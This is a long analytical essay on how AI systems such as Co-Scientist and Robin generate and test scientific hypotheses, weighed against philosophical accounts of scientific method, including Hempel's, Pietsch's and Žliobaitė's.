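On 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's ratings of its hypotheses rose as it computed for longer. This is weak evidence that the hypotheses improved, because the system awards the ratings itself. On 11 goals, experts ranked its proposals against those of three ordinary language models. Co-Scientist had the best average rank of the four, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), but random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5.

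Laboratory tests are more informative. The researchers had Co-Scientist propose treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, that nobody had previously tried against the disease, even in the laboratory. Experts selected three from its ranked list, and people tested them on cells. Two had little effect on the leukaemia cells described in the results. The third, KIRA6, blocks a protein called IRE1α. The table shows the concentration that reduced the growth of each kind of cell by half:

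| Cells | Type | Concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Control, not leukaemia | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KIRA6 was 18 times as potent against KG-1a cells as against the control cells. But two of the four kinds of leukaemia cell were less sensitive than the control. Halving the growth of one of them, MOLM-13, took almost ten times the concentration needed for the control cells, so KIRA6 did badly as a general treatment for this leukaemia. The researchers suggest that blocking IRE1α may work best against primitive leukaemia cells that resemble stem cells, as KG-1a cells do. They reached this hypothesis after seeing the results, but it isn't ad hoc in Hempel's sense, because it implies that other primitive leukaemia cells should also be sensitive.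 The experiment also relies on the auxiliary assumption that KIRA6 stops cells growing by blocking IRE1α. If KIRA6 affects other proteins too, the cells may have stopped growing for a reason unrelated to IRE1α.

In another trial, microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA carrying antibiotic-resistance genes spread between many species of bacteria. They had already found the answer by experiment but had not published it. In two days, the system produced a top-ranked hypothesis that matched their finding that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses that infect bacteria. Zhang (2026), in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, reports that one of the microbiologists, Tiago Costa, compared this to starting a 100-metre race at the 30-metre mark. The result is impressive, but the microbiologists had chosen a question they knew had an answer, and finding such a question can take years.

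### Robin and the retina

In these projects, Co-Scientist mainly proposed hypotheses. Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, also analyses the results and uses them to propose the next experiments. *Nature* published the papers on both systems on 19 May 2026. The earlier preprint, *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), describes the system's use in a project on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

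Given only the name of the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might contribute to it, and a laboratory test for each. A language model compared the proposals in pairs, and the winning proposal involved phagocytosis, the process by which cells at the back of the eye take in and break down debris. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and ranked 30 drugs that might increase phagocytosis.

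The researchers tested the top five. Robin had suggested measuring how well the cells took in fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used beads that glow inside the cell, because these were available. They uploaded the data and told Robin what kind of analysis to run. Robin found that Y-27632, a compound that inhibits ROCK enzymes, increased phagocytosis. It then suggested measuring which genes became more active in the treated cells. The activity of one gene, ABCA1, whose protein carries fats out of cells, had tripled.

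Robin proposed a second list of drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma. Robin's analysis showed a 7.5-fold increase in phagocytosis, but people who analysed the data found a 1.75-fold increase.

Both analyses show an increase, but multiplying an effect by 7.5 is very different from adding 75 per cent. Ghareeb and colleagues don't explain the gap, but they note that an analyst must decide which measurements come from single living cells, that human experts differ about this, and that Robin's analyses can vary between runs. To deal with the variation, Robin can run ten analyses and look for a consensus. This helps with random mistakes but not with a mistake that all ten runs share, which is a real possibility when the same model produces them from the same instructions.

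Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues wrote in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025) that people carried out the physical experiments but that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". That is too strong, since people chose the disease, replaced the cell fragments with beads and wrote the instructions for the analysis. The preprint's abstract describes automating "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process" and discovering a new treatment. The *Nature* abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), is more modest, claiming only that Robin automated hypothesis generation and data analysis and found "promising therapeutic candidates".

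"Candidates" is the right word, because the case for ripasudil has two steps:

1. Ripasudil makes cells in the retina take in more debris.
2. If these cells take in more debris, patients lose less of their sight.

The experiments tested the first step, with beads in place of debris. They did not test the second step, for which the evidence is that phagocytosis works poorly in people with the disease. A trial in patients could show that ripasudil increases phagocytosis but has no effect on sight. Rodriques and colleagues describe later work in a 2026 update, including tests on cells from human donors, but it strengthens the evidence only for the first step.

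Robin's idea was also close to published work, since one of the papers Robin found had already shown that Y-27632 increases phagocytosis in human retinal cells. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses from both systems as largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that". According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, FutureHouse agreed that the discovery was not a bold leap, but said it would have been very hard for people to make without the agents.

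Both descriptions could be correct. King recalls that in 1986 Don Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Swanson noticed that one set of papers linked fish oil to blood thickness and another linked blood thickness to the syndrome, though no paper had linked all three. Each step in such a chain may be obvious to a specialist, but few people read both sets of papers.

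### A pattern near a known enzyme

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, announced the first discovery from its new biology laboratory. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) explains that Claude agents there read the literature and form hypotheses, which human scientists test. A system of 950 agents had searched libraries of DNA sequences for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. Anthropic said that nobody had described the pattern before, and that it resembled the one that led to the gene-editing technique CRISPR.

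Some biologists objected that finding unusual genes next to repeated sequences is often the easy part. The objection is fair on Hempel's account. "This pattern occurs here" is an observation, which anyone can check by searching the same libraries. A hypothesis would be a claim about what the enzyme and the repeats do, for example that the cell uses them to recognise viruses, and would imply that cells without them are infected more easily. MIT Technology Review points out that working out what an enzyme does is a separate step after finding an interesting sequence.

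MIT Technology Review also reports that critics pointed to earlier research and suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. Some people object more generally to AI companies presenting their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like the microscope. They argue that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools. The magazine accepts that narrowing down a huge number of sequences is valuable in itself, but wants a clear standard for what counts as a discovery.

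Earlier research does not affect whether the pattern exists, though it may affect who deserves credit. The conclusions we can draw about the agents depend on how much people guided the search. If people told them roughly where to look, the finding is evidence that agents can search quickly, but not that they can recognise by themselves which patterns are interesting. To find out whether they can, Anthropic could publish the agents' instructions and have another group repeat the search with less guidance.

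### Hypotheses in Hempel's form

Co-Scientist and Robin draw their hypotheses from the literature. *DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead makes a language model state each hypothesis as a deductive-nomological explanation, in which laws and particular conditions together imply the phenomenon. Hempel meant this as an account of finished explanations and denied that any general rule leads to new ones, so using it to generate hypotheses is bold.

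The program starts from a research paper and identifies the phenomenon to explain. The model then describes the process that produced the phenomenon and lists the general kinds of thing involved, such as words and their frequencies. It searches other papers for laws that relate these kinds, and scores each law on its relevance, its logic, how easy it is to test and whether anyone has already used it for this purpose. Finally, it builds a deduction that uses one of the best-scoring laws. Describing the process is meant to exclude accidental correlations. Lin and colleagues took this step from Wesley Salmon, who held that whatever explains an event must be part of the causal process that led to it.

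They tried this on three famous papers about neural networks. For each paper, four language models each produced five law-based ideas and one directly prompted idea, for a total of 60 law-based ideas and 12 direct ones. Four language models and three human experts scored every idea for validity, novelty, significance and potential. In the language models' scoring, the best law-based idea in each group of five averaged 53 points out of 80, compared with 46.33 for the direct idea.

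This comparison favours the pipeline, because it sets the best of five against a single attempt. Even if both methods were equally good, the best of five would beat a sixth idea five times out of six. Comparing averages is fairer, and the law-based ideas still scored significantly higher on average with both groups of judges. The difference in medians was significant for the human experts but not for the language models.

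Good scores show only that the judges liked the ideas. Lin and colleagues also turned the two highest-scoring ideas into working programs:

- **A Transformer that treats text as continuous.** In theory it needs fewer calculations for long texts. In practice it trained more slowly than the ordinary version, which software engineers have spent years optimising.
- **A compact way to represent words.** Common words each get their own list of numbers, while a shared formula builds the lists for rare words from their letters. One version did well with far fewer adjustable numbers, but another learned poorly.

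They did not build any of the directly prompted ideas, so we can't tell whether those would have worked as well.

What the pipeline counts as a law is also questionable. One of the top-ranked "laws" for one paper was residual learning, the technique the paper introduced. A technique is not a regularity in nature, and explaining a network's success by the technique it uses is nearly circular. The word program is named after Heaps' law, which Lin and colleagues describe as ranking words by frequency. That is actually Zipf's law, whereas Heaps' law describes how the number of different words grows with the length of a text. The program works equally well under either name, which suggests that the law contributed little to the deduction.

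The main difficulty, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge, is that language models mostly fail to tell laws from generalisations that merely happen to be true. Philosophers have no agreed test for this distinction either. Requiring a real causal process does not help much, because the pipeline uses the same model to identify which processes are real. The pipeline can therefore guarantee that a hypothesis looks like one of Hempel's explanations, but not that it meets his conditions.

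### Mistakes, and what happens after them

Agents can miss things that an experienced scientist would notice. Zhang reports King's view that experimental plans written by AI look complete but are often unreliable, like a soufflé recipe in the hands of an inexperienced cook. Zhang also describes a Stanford geneticist who gave an AI system called Kosmos a data set with 30 million rows. Kosmos ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. After the geneticist pointed this out, it found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed. The system could do the analysis but had not identified which information mattered. Hempel thought investigators need a hypothesis to know this, and here the geneticist supplied one.

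The literature is another source of error. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers and has little access to failed experiments, since scientists seldom publish them. If ten laboratories have tried a drug and only the one that saw an effect published, the literature available to the system will contain one success and no failures.

The hypothetico-deductive method also requires investigators to give up or change a hypothesis when the evidence goes against it. Adam did this by assigning a probability to each hypothesis and revising it after each experiment. If two rival hypotheses start out equally probable, and a result is three times as likely on the first as on the second, the first should have a probability of 75 per cent after the result. This calculation does not depend on how the hypothesis is worded or who proposed it.

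A language model follows no such rule unless somebody adds one. Robin changed its list of drugs after the first experiment, but that experiment had succeeded, and Robin could move from one ROCK inhibitor to another without abandoning a hypothesis. A more revealing test would be to give Robin altered data in which no ROCK inhibitor had any effect. A good investigator would then turn to other drugs or ask whether the beads were a fair substitute for debris. If Robin kept recommending ROCK inhibitors, its success with ripasudil would seem to owe more to persisting with a lucky first idea than to learning from experiments.

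### Does it matter that nobody can follow the reasoning?

People could inspect Adam's reasoning because every hypothesis followed from a model they could read. Nobody can trace in the same way why Gemini suggested KIRA6. Duede argued, using the example of knots, that this opacity does no harm when a network only suggests an idea and something else supplies the evidence for it.

The argument works well for KIRA6. The evidence that it slows the growth of KG-1a cells is that the cells grew more slowly when researchers added it. That evidence would be the same if they had picked the compound at random. Strevens's iron rule also supports the argument, since it restricts how scientists argue for a hypothesis but not where they get it.

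It works less well for Robin, which also analysed the data. The claim that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold rests on Robin's decisions about which cells to count, and these decisions belong to justification. But the opacity is only partial, because Robin writes its analysis as a program that people can read and run again, even though they can't follow how the language model came to write it. People also analysed the data separately and found the figure of 1.75. Anyone who uses such a system should therefore check the analysis much more carefully than the origin of the idea.

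Duede's argument also covers only the ideas that people go on to test. Robin ranked 30 drugs in its first round, and the researchers tested five. If it placed an effective drug twentieth for a bad reason, no experiment would reveal the mistake. If the ranking came with reasons, someone might notice that the drug had lost points for a side effect that does not occur when it is given as eye drops. Robin and Co-Scientist give written reasons for their rankings, which helps if those reasons determined the order. Laboratories could also test a few low-ranked drugs chosen at random, to estimate how many effective ones they are missing.

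### When is a suggestion worth testing?

Even if opacity does not harm the test, a laboratory needs a reason to test one idea rather than another. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, observe that philosophers have tended to assume, without explaining how, that networks can supply such reasons. The paper distinguishes pursuing an idea from accepting it, which takes much stronger evidence. An unlikely idea may be worth pursuing if its truth would matter a great deal, or if ruling it out takes few resources.

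They measure the worth of pursuing an idea as its expected epistemic value minus its expected practical cost. "Epistemic value" means how much the result would contribute to what scientists want to know. Pursuit can end in accepting the idea, rejecting it or remaining undecided, and each outcome has a probability, a value and a cost. Suppose that finding an effective drug is worth 100 units, ruling one out is worth 5, and an unclear result is worth nothing:

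| | Accept | Reject | Undecided | Expected value | Cost | Worth of pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug picked without a system | 5% | 85% | 10% | 9.25 | 10 | −0.75 |
| System picks likelier drugs | 20% | 70% | 10% | 23.5 | 10 | 13.5 |
| System makes pursuit cheaper | 5% | 85% | 10% | 9.25 | 4 | 5.25 |

In the first row, the laboratory should spend its money on something else. A system can change this by suggesting ideas that are more likely to succeed or more valuable if they do, or by lowering the cost. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues use AlphaFold as their main example, because a predicted structure gives biologists a plausible starting point and saves them time and money.

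Co-Scientist and Robin clearly reduce the time researchers spend reading. Robin's reviews covered some 550 papers, which would take a person months. The systems do little to reduce the cost of the experiments, which people still have to carry out. Generating more ideas can even make it harder to choose which to test, because more of them compete for the same laboratory time. The philosopher Charles Peirce, whom Curtis-Trudel and colleagues quote, already complained of an "overwhelming flood" of proposals, each expensive to verify.

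A system's ranking is therefore a good reason to pursue an idea mainly if its top-ranked ideas are more likely to succeed than those a laboratory would otherwise have tested. The leukaemia results don't establish this. One of the three new compounds showed clear promise, and three of another five drugs, most of which already had some evidence in their favour, slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. But many substances slow the growth of cells in a dish, and the experiments included no comparison group of drugs picked by oncologists unaided or drawn at random from the same list. If two in five randomly chosen drugs would have done as well, the laboratory is in the situation described in the first row of the table but believes it is in the one described in the second.

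Curtis-Trudel and colleagues call this mistake an "illusion of pursuitworthiness", and they think the speed and ease of deep learning encourage it. A fluent report with dozens of references may strengthen the illusion, because it makes an idea seem better supported without making it more likely to succeed. A laboratory could measure the illusion's size by mixing a system's ten best suggestions with ten from specialists and ten drawn at random, testing all thirty without telling the experimenters the source of each, and counting the successes in each group.

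## Whether scientific method has changed

A laboratory can test whether an AI system gives it better ideas than its own specialists do, but nobody can run that experiment on science as a whole, so researchers have counted publications instead. One large count from 2026 covers what scientists study, and another covers which techniques they use.

### Counting papers

In the first count, published in *Nature*, Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed over forty million natural science papers, according to Manyika. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others and received five times as many citations, but science as a whole covered a narrower range of questions. Suppose ten groups study ten different topics and each publishes one paper a year. Five of them adopt AI, triple their output and all move to whichever of their five topics has the most data. The ten groups then publish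 20 papers a year instead of 10, on six topics instead of ten.

Manyika attributes the narrowing mostly to AI's current abilities, which draw researchers to questions with plenty of data. This is a change in what scientists study, but they could still be testing their hypotheses exactly as before. Comparing AI users with non-users also does not show by itself that AI caused the extra output, since well-funded and productive scientists may be quicker to adopt it.

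The second count is closer to the question of method. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures in his field. One uses transparent models to learn how a phenomenon works, and the other judges a model by the accuracy of its predictions. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, asked whether the second culture is displacing the first. They searched the OpenAlex catalogue for publications with at least one of 255 terms, from "linear regression" to "ChatGPT", in the title or abstract, and found 4,945,090 from 1990 to 2025. They labelled each technique by its purpose. Linear and logistic regression, whose fitted formulas people can read, went under "inference", and neural networks went under "prediction".

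Over the whole period, logistic regression was the most common term, appearing in 11 per cent of the publications, compared with 4 per cent for deep learning. Since 2016, both kinds of regression have lost share while deep learning has grown rapidly. Méndez Isla and colleagues describe a first wave, between 2015 and 2021, in which researchers turned to networks that they could train on their own data and describe in a methods section. In the second wave, after 2022, the use of large language models grew fastest. With these models, a company controls the training data, the weights and the updates, and the researcher controls only the prompt. This makes results harder to check, because the company can change a model before anyone repeats the study.

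Méndez Isla and colleagues also conclude that predictive performance is becoming the dominant standard, even in health and social science, where readers used to expect interpretable models. Their evidence is too weak to support this, because a term in an abstract shows that someone mentioned a technique, but not what they wanted from it. Under these labels, Google's flu formula would count as inference because it was a linear regression, although Google used it only to estimate a number, and the graph network that led researchers to rediscover Newton's law of gravitation would count as prediction. Scientists may also stop mentioning a technique in abstracts once it has become routine.

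The comparison with each field's overall growth is also hard to interpret. Méndez Isla and colleagues describe it as the growth of a term's *share* of the machine-learning literature, relative to the growth of the whole field. Suppose a field grows by 5 per cent a year, its machine-learning literature grows by 20 per cent, and a technique keeps a steady tenth of that literature. The technique also grows by 20 per cent, but its share stays the same, so the measure is 1/1.05, or about 0.95, and the technique appears to be growing more slowly than the field. If they calculated it as described, a value below 1 doesn't show that scientists are abandoning regression.

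### An old form of induction

Several philosophers and scientists have tried to answer the question by argument. In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) argues that the logic of machine learning is centuries old. In the most familiar kind of induction, confidence grows with the number of similar cases. Pietsch thinks neural networks, including language models, use "variational induction", in which confidence depends on how varied the cases are.

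Its main tool is the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill made famous in the nineteenth century. An investigator compares two cases that agree in every relevant respect except one. If the phenomenon occurs in only one of them, the difference is relevant to it. A companion method identifies a circumstance as irrelevant if the phenomenon stays the same when that circumstance changes. People use both methods when they flip the switches in an unfamiliar room one at a time to find the one that works the ceiling light. Semmelweis used the companion method to rule out the priest's bell as a cause of the deaths, since just as many women died after he had the priest silence it.

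Pietsch illustrates how text can provide such comparisons with sentences like "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'". The model has to predict the last word:

| Term used | English word | Language | Word to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| word | dog | German | Hund |
| token | dog | German | Hund |
| word | dog | French | chien |
| word | cat | German | Katze |

The first two rows show that replacing "word" with "token" makes no difference. Comparing the first row with each of the last two shows that the language and the English word both matter. A model that ignores the language will get the first or third sentence wrong, which will raise its loss. Training will gradually correct this error, even though the model doesn't compare sentences in pairs as we did here. Pietsch adds that developers look for text from as many sources as possible and delete repeated sentences, which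 would be odd if models learned mainly from repetition.

Oliver Buchholz and Eric Raidl have argued instead that networks follow the hypothetico-deductive method, since training rejects one hypothesis after another. Pietsch replies that training adjusts a model slightly rather than discarding it, and involves no bold guesses. He also holds that developers' choices, such as the number of layers, assume nothing about language itself, which brings him closer to Anderson than to Andrews. But Hempel did not restrict where hypotheses come from, so training can be inductive even if scientists then test the finished model as Hempel described.

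A more serious difficulty is that the data may lack the necessary comparisons. Pietsch acknowledges an objection from Serena Galli that several models can fit the same evidence when two circumstances always occur together. For example, the network that fitted ellipses to a planet's last hundred positions was never trained on two planets with the same present state and different pasts, so no comparison could have shown that the past was irrelevant. Pietsch answers Galli partly by pointing out that networks have to compress information, which favours simple models, but this network could predict well with an ellipse.

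Pietsch also gives the example of predicting wet streets from rain and raincoats. If rain always accompanies wet streets and raincoats do so 95 per cent of the time, a model trained to minimise its errors should learn to use only the rain. This holds only if the data include rain. If they don't, the model will use the raincoats, whereas an experimenter could hand out raincoats on a dry day and see that the street stayed dry. Training can therefore follow the same logic as an experiment without providing the same evidence.

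### Instruments that learn

Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, compares trained models to measuring instruments. A mercury thermometer relies on a fixed physical relation between temperature and the height of the mercury column. Its maker checks it against known temperatures, and scientists decide afterwards what the readings mean. A network that estimates a physical property from an image has learned the relation between the two from examples. The choice of examples, the loss function and some of the reasoning that scientists used to do after measuring have become part of the measuring procedure.

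This affects how scientists check their results. Calibrating a network shows how well it works on one kind of data, as with the cancer network and the slides from one hospital. Replication becomes harder to interpret too. If two laboratories get different results from nominally the same model, the cause may be a difference in training data or a software update rather than a mistake in either experiment. Žliobaitė also warns that scientists may accept a confidence score in place of their own judgement, much as some have done with statistical significance.

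In Žliobaitė's view, calibration, replication and peer review remain essential but are no longer enough. That implies that scientific method is being extended rather than replaced. A laboratory would still calibrate its instruments, but it would also have to report the data they were trained on and test them on data from elsewhere. This fits the use of AlphaFold well, since biologists often use its predicted structures where they would otherwise have used measured ones.

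However, the comparison with a thermometer may be too generous. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) points out that temperature is defined independently of any particular thermometer, whereas a learned model defines how observations become a number, and several models may be equally acceptable. Suppose two networks estimate pain from photographs of faces, and both agree with nurses' ratings 90 per cent of the time. They may still disagree about a particular patient, and there may be no further standard to show which is right. Early thermometers had a milder form of this problem, because mercury and alcohol expand differently. Physicists eventually settled the matter with a theory of temperature, but nobody has a comparable theory of pain.

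The comparison with measuring instruments also fits some uses of AI better than others. A ten-day weather forecast predicts weather that hasn't happened yet, so it isn't a measurement. Adam measured how yeast grew, but unlike a measuring instrument, it also chose which hypothesis to test.

### Understanding as something people share

Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, focus more on what scientists want from their results than on how they get them. They favour the view that understanding a system involves describing its features, communicating them so that other people can reconstruct them in their own minds, and, where possible, controlling the system. Understanding in this sense belongs to a community of inquirers, so a correct prediction that nobody can explain to a colleague doesn't provide it.

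Ting and colleagues' main example is the evolution of galaxies. Astronomers know the basic forces involved, and their simulations reproduce much of what telescopes show. They still want to know which sequence of events produced a given kind of galaxy and which of the many processes in the simulation mattered, and another equation would not tell them. For the same reason, Ting and colleagues are unimpressed by programs that rediscover Newton's laws. They say this work has had little effect on astronomy, where most discoveries begin with new observations that do not fit existing theories.

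They also distinguish solving problems from finding them. Herbert Simon, one of the programmers of BACON, called a problem well-structured if it has a clear goal and test of success, as solving an equation does. Much of research is ill-structured, because scientists first have to notice that something is puzzling and decide how to ask about it. Ting and colleagues report that experienced researchers often find AI poor at this. They worry that, as AI makes some projects easier, scientists will choose questions because they are easy to answer rather than because they are important. This would explain the narrowing of topics that Hao and colleagues found, though the narrowing could have other causes.

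The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that understanding must be shared to the claim that it must be human. If understanding requires communication, an AI system that described a galaxy's history well enough for astronomers to reason with the description would seem to meet much of the requirement. Ting and colleagues accept that the present limits of language models may be only technical. Reports of what earlier models did badly are weak evidence about later ones, so the case for a distinctively human role needs other support.

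Ting and colleagues emphasize people, but they are also open to opaque models. Two decades ago, some astronomers thought that anyone who relied on computer simulations was not doing real theory. Astronomers now accept simulations, with known limitations, as part of how they understand the sky. Ting and colleagues think trained models could follow the same path. They call the resulting understanding "pragmatic understanding", which is the ability, in varying degrees, to use knowledge and tools reliably for a purpose. On this view, AI may change how astronomers come to understand something, but their reasons for wanting to understand it remain the same.

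### Standards for artificial scientists

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment in particle physics and the function of every protein. They think it would not satisfy scientists, who would want to know how it reached its answers. They agree with Ting and colleagues on this point, but they want a definition of understanding that could apply to a machine as well as to a person.

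The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed, roughly, that scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. For example, someone who grasps the kinetic theory of gases can tell at once that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure inside, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. This test depends on what someone can do, not on how understanding feels, so in principle a machine could pass it.

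The proposal has already influenced the design of a program. Krenn and other physicists wanted to learn from computer-designed experiments in quantum optics, but they usually needed weeks to work out why a design succeeded. In 2021 they introduced Theseus, which represents experiments as simplified graphs. From one of its solutions, they immediately saw the principle behind a method for producing entangled particles and extended it to more complicated cases.

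Simplification does not always succeed. Krenn and two other physicists used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors and obtained more than a dozen designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive than existing ones. Other software can check the calculations, but after half a year of study the physicists still could not identify the general idea that made the designs work. Krenn and Champion expect such cases to become common. They point out that people learn from one another by talking, not by inspecting one another's neurons, and propose building a "Teacher AI" that would explain machine discoveries, set exercises and check whether its students had understood.

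This probably does not free understanding from human standards. Recognising a consequence "without exact calculation" helps people because they calculate slowly. A machine that can do the full calculation in a millisecond has less need of a shortcut, so the test might show only whether it can imitate a human limitation. Krenn and Champion admit that this part of the definition is hard to apply to algorithms. They replaced it with a test of whether a machine can teach what it knows, but concede that such a test cannot be done on a large scale. If the students are people, this test too measures understanding by what people can learn.

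The detectors show that people can have a design they do not understand, but not that the program understood it, since a search can find a good design without understanding why it is good. Other scientific standards are as hard to define as understanding. In another project, more than a hundred research leaders rated how interesting they found AI-generated ideas. Krenn and Champion now have over four thousand such ratings but still cannot say what makes an idea interesting.

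### Fields with many partial theories

In *Science in the Age of Algorithms*, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) predict a larger change, though not in every science, and compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory, having realised that machines no longer had to stand where a steam engine could drive them.

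Mullainathan and Rambachan argue that the textbook picture of science, in which a new theory replaces the old one, fits planetary motion but not what they call the "patchwork sciences", such as economics, psychology, medicine and much of chemistry. Economists, for example, once assumed that people discount future rewards at a constant rate. They later found that people are especially impatient about the immediate future, but they still use both theories, depending on the problem. Chemists know the equation that governs molecules, yet they predict reactions with a collection of more local rules. Researchers in such fields mostly rely on experience to decide which theory to use where.

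Mullainathan and Rambachan define a theory as a restricted set of functions, like the straight lines in the spring example. Because the set is restricted, researchers can fit a theory to little data and apply it in other settings. A flexible network may predict better in a setting with plenty of data, but it may not transfer as well. Mullainathan and Rambachan suggest three uses for algorithms.

The first is finding where theories fail. Expected utility theory holds that people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability. It implies that someone who prefers a certain £3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of £4,000 should also prefer a 25 per cent chance of £3,000 to a 20 per cent chance of £4,000, because both probabilities have been divided by four. Many people instead switch to the chance of £4,000. Mullainathan and Rambachan trained a model on people's choices and had a program search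 for small examples where the model and the theory disagreed most. The program rediscovered this anomaly and found new ones. In experiments, people violated the theory in the new cases about as often as in the well-known ones. Binz and colleagues used Centaur in much the same way to correct a theory of how people choose products.

The second job is to learn from a record of past successes and failures which theory works in which setting. This could make expert judgement easier to examine, but the record helps only if the new setting resembles the old ones in the respects that matter. For example, Google's formula for estimating flu from searches had a good record until people began to search differently.

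Mullainathan and Rambachan make the third and most radical suggestion, that scientists could store theories as trained models instead of equations, provided that these models transfer across settings as good theories do. They think that mathematics became the language of theory because people can read it, and that algorithms do not need the same language.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *Abduction, Judgment, and Algorithms*, doubt that this is feasible yet, because current models often fail to capture causes. The evidence includes the study Mullainathan and Rambachan co-wrote, in which a network predicted orbits but not forces. Mullainathan and Rambachan acknowledge the gap and describe today's models as matching patterns without representing the world that produces them. Agrawal and colleagues also ask whether the change would be desirable, since the complete theory might exist only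 inside an AI system, with scientists understanding fragments of it.

These objections do not apply to the first job, because it produces a short example that anyone can read and test. The third job would require changing what counts as a theory. A model that transfers well has passed demanding tests of prediction, but Hempel and Strevens would want to know which laws or causes it contains.

### Where the positions conflict

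Most of these claims concern different parts of science, so they conflict less than they seem to:

| Position | What it mainly concerns | Has it changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Pietsch | How scientists find hypotheses | The scale has, but not the logic |
| Žliobaitė | How they test them | Yes, because the old checks are no longer enough |
| Ting and colleagues | What they aim for | No, they still want understanding they can share |
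| Krenn and Champion | What counts as an explanation that gives understanding | It may have to, if machines do science |
| Mullainathan and Rambachan | How they find hypotheses, and what counts as a theory that explains | Both will, in fields with many partial theories |

Pietsch and Žliobaitė can both be right, because a network may use a very old logic to find a pattern and still need new kinds of checking. Duede's argument about opacity is also consistent with large changes in how scientists find hypotheses and no change in how they justify them.

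Pietsch disagrees with Mullainathan and Rambachan about whether training on varied data teaches a model what causes what. To help settle this, researchers could train a network on data where two circumstances always occur together, then separate them and see which one its predictions follow. They could repeat this with increasingly varied training data. If Pietsch is right, the errors should disappear once the data contain the relevant comparisons, but if they persist, varied data is not enough.

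Mullainathan and Rambachan's program found anomalies, but people had already chosen the theory, supplied the data and defined what counted as a disagreement. In Simon's terms, they had turned an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one. The program's success shows that a machine can do part of the work of finding problems. It doesn't contradict Ting and colleagues, because it doesn't show that a machine can do the part they had in mind.

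The disagreement between Ting and colleagues and Krenn and Champion is harder to settle by experiment. If a Teacher AI explained the gravitational-wave detectors so well that students could say, without calculating, how moving a mirror would affect the sensitivity, both sides would agree that the students understood the detectors. Physicists could carry on without deciding whether the AI did too. That question would matter more if machines designed and built the detectors and analysed the signals, and no person could say why the detectors worked. On the account Ting and colleagues favour, nobody would then understand the detectors. Krenn and Champion could reply that the machines might, but would first need a test of understanding that does not depend on a human student.
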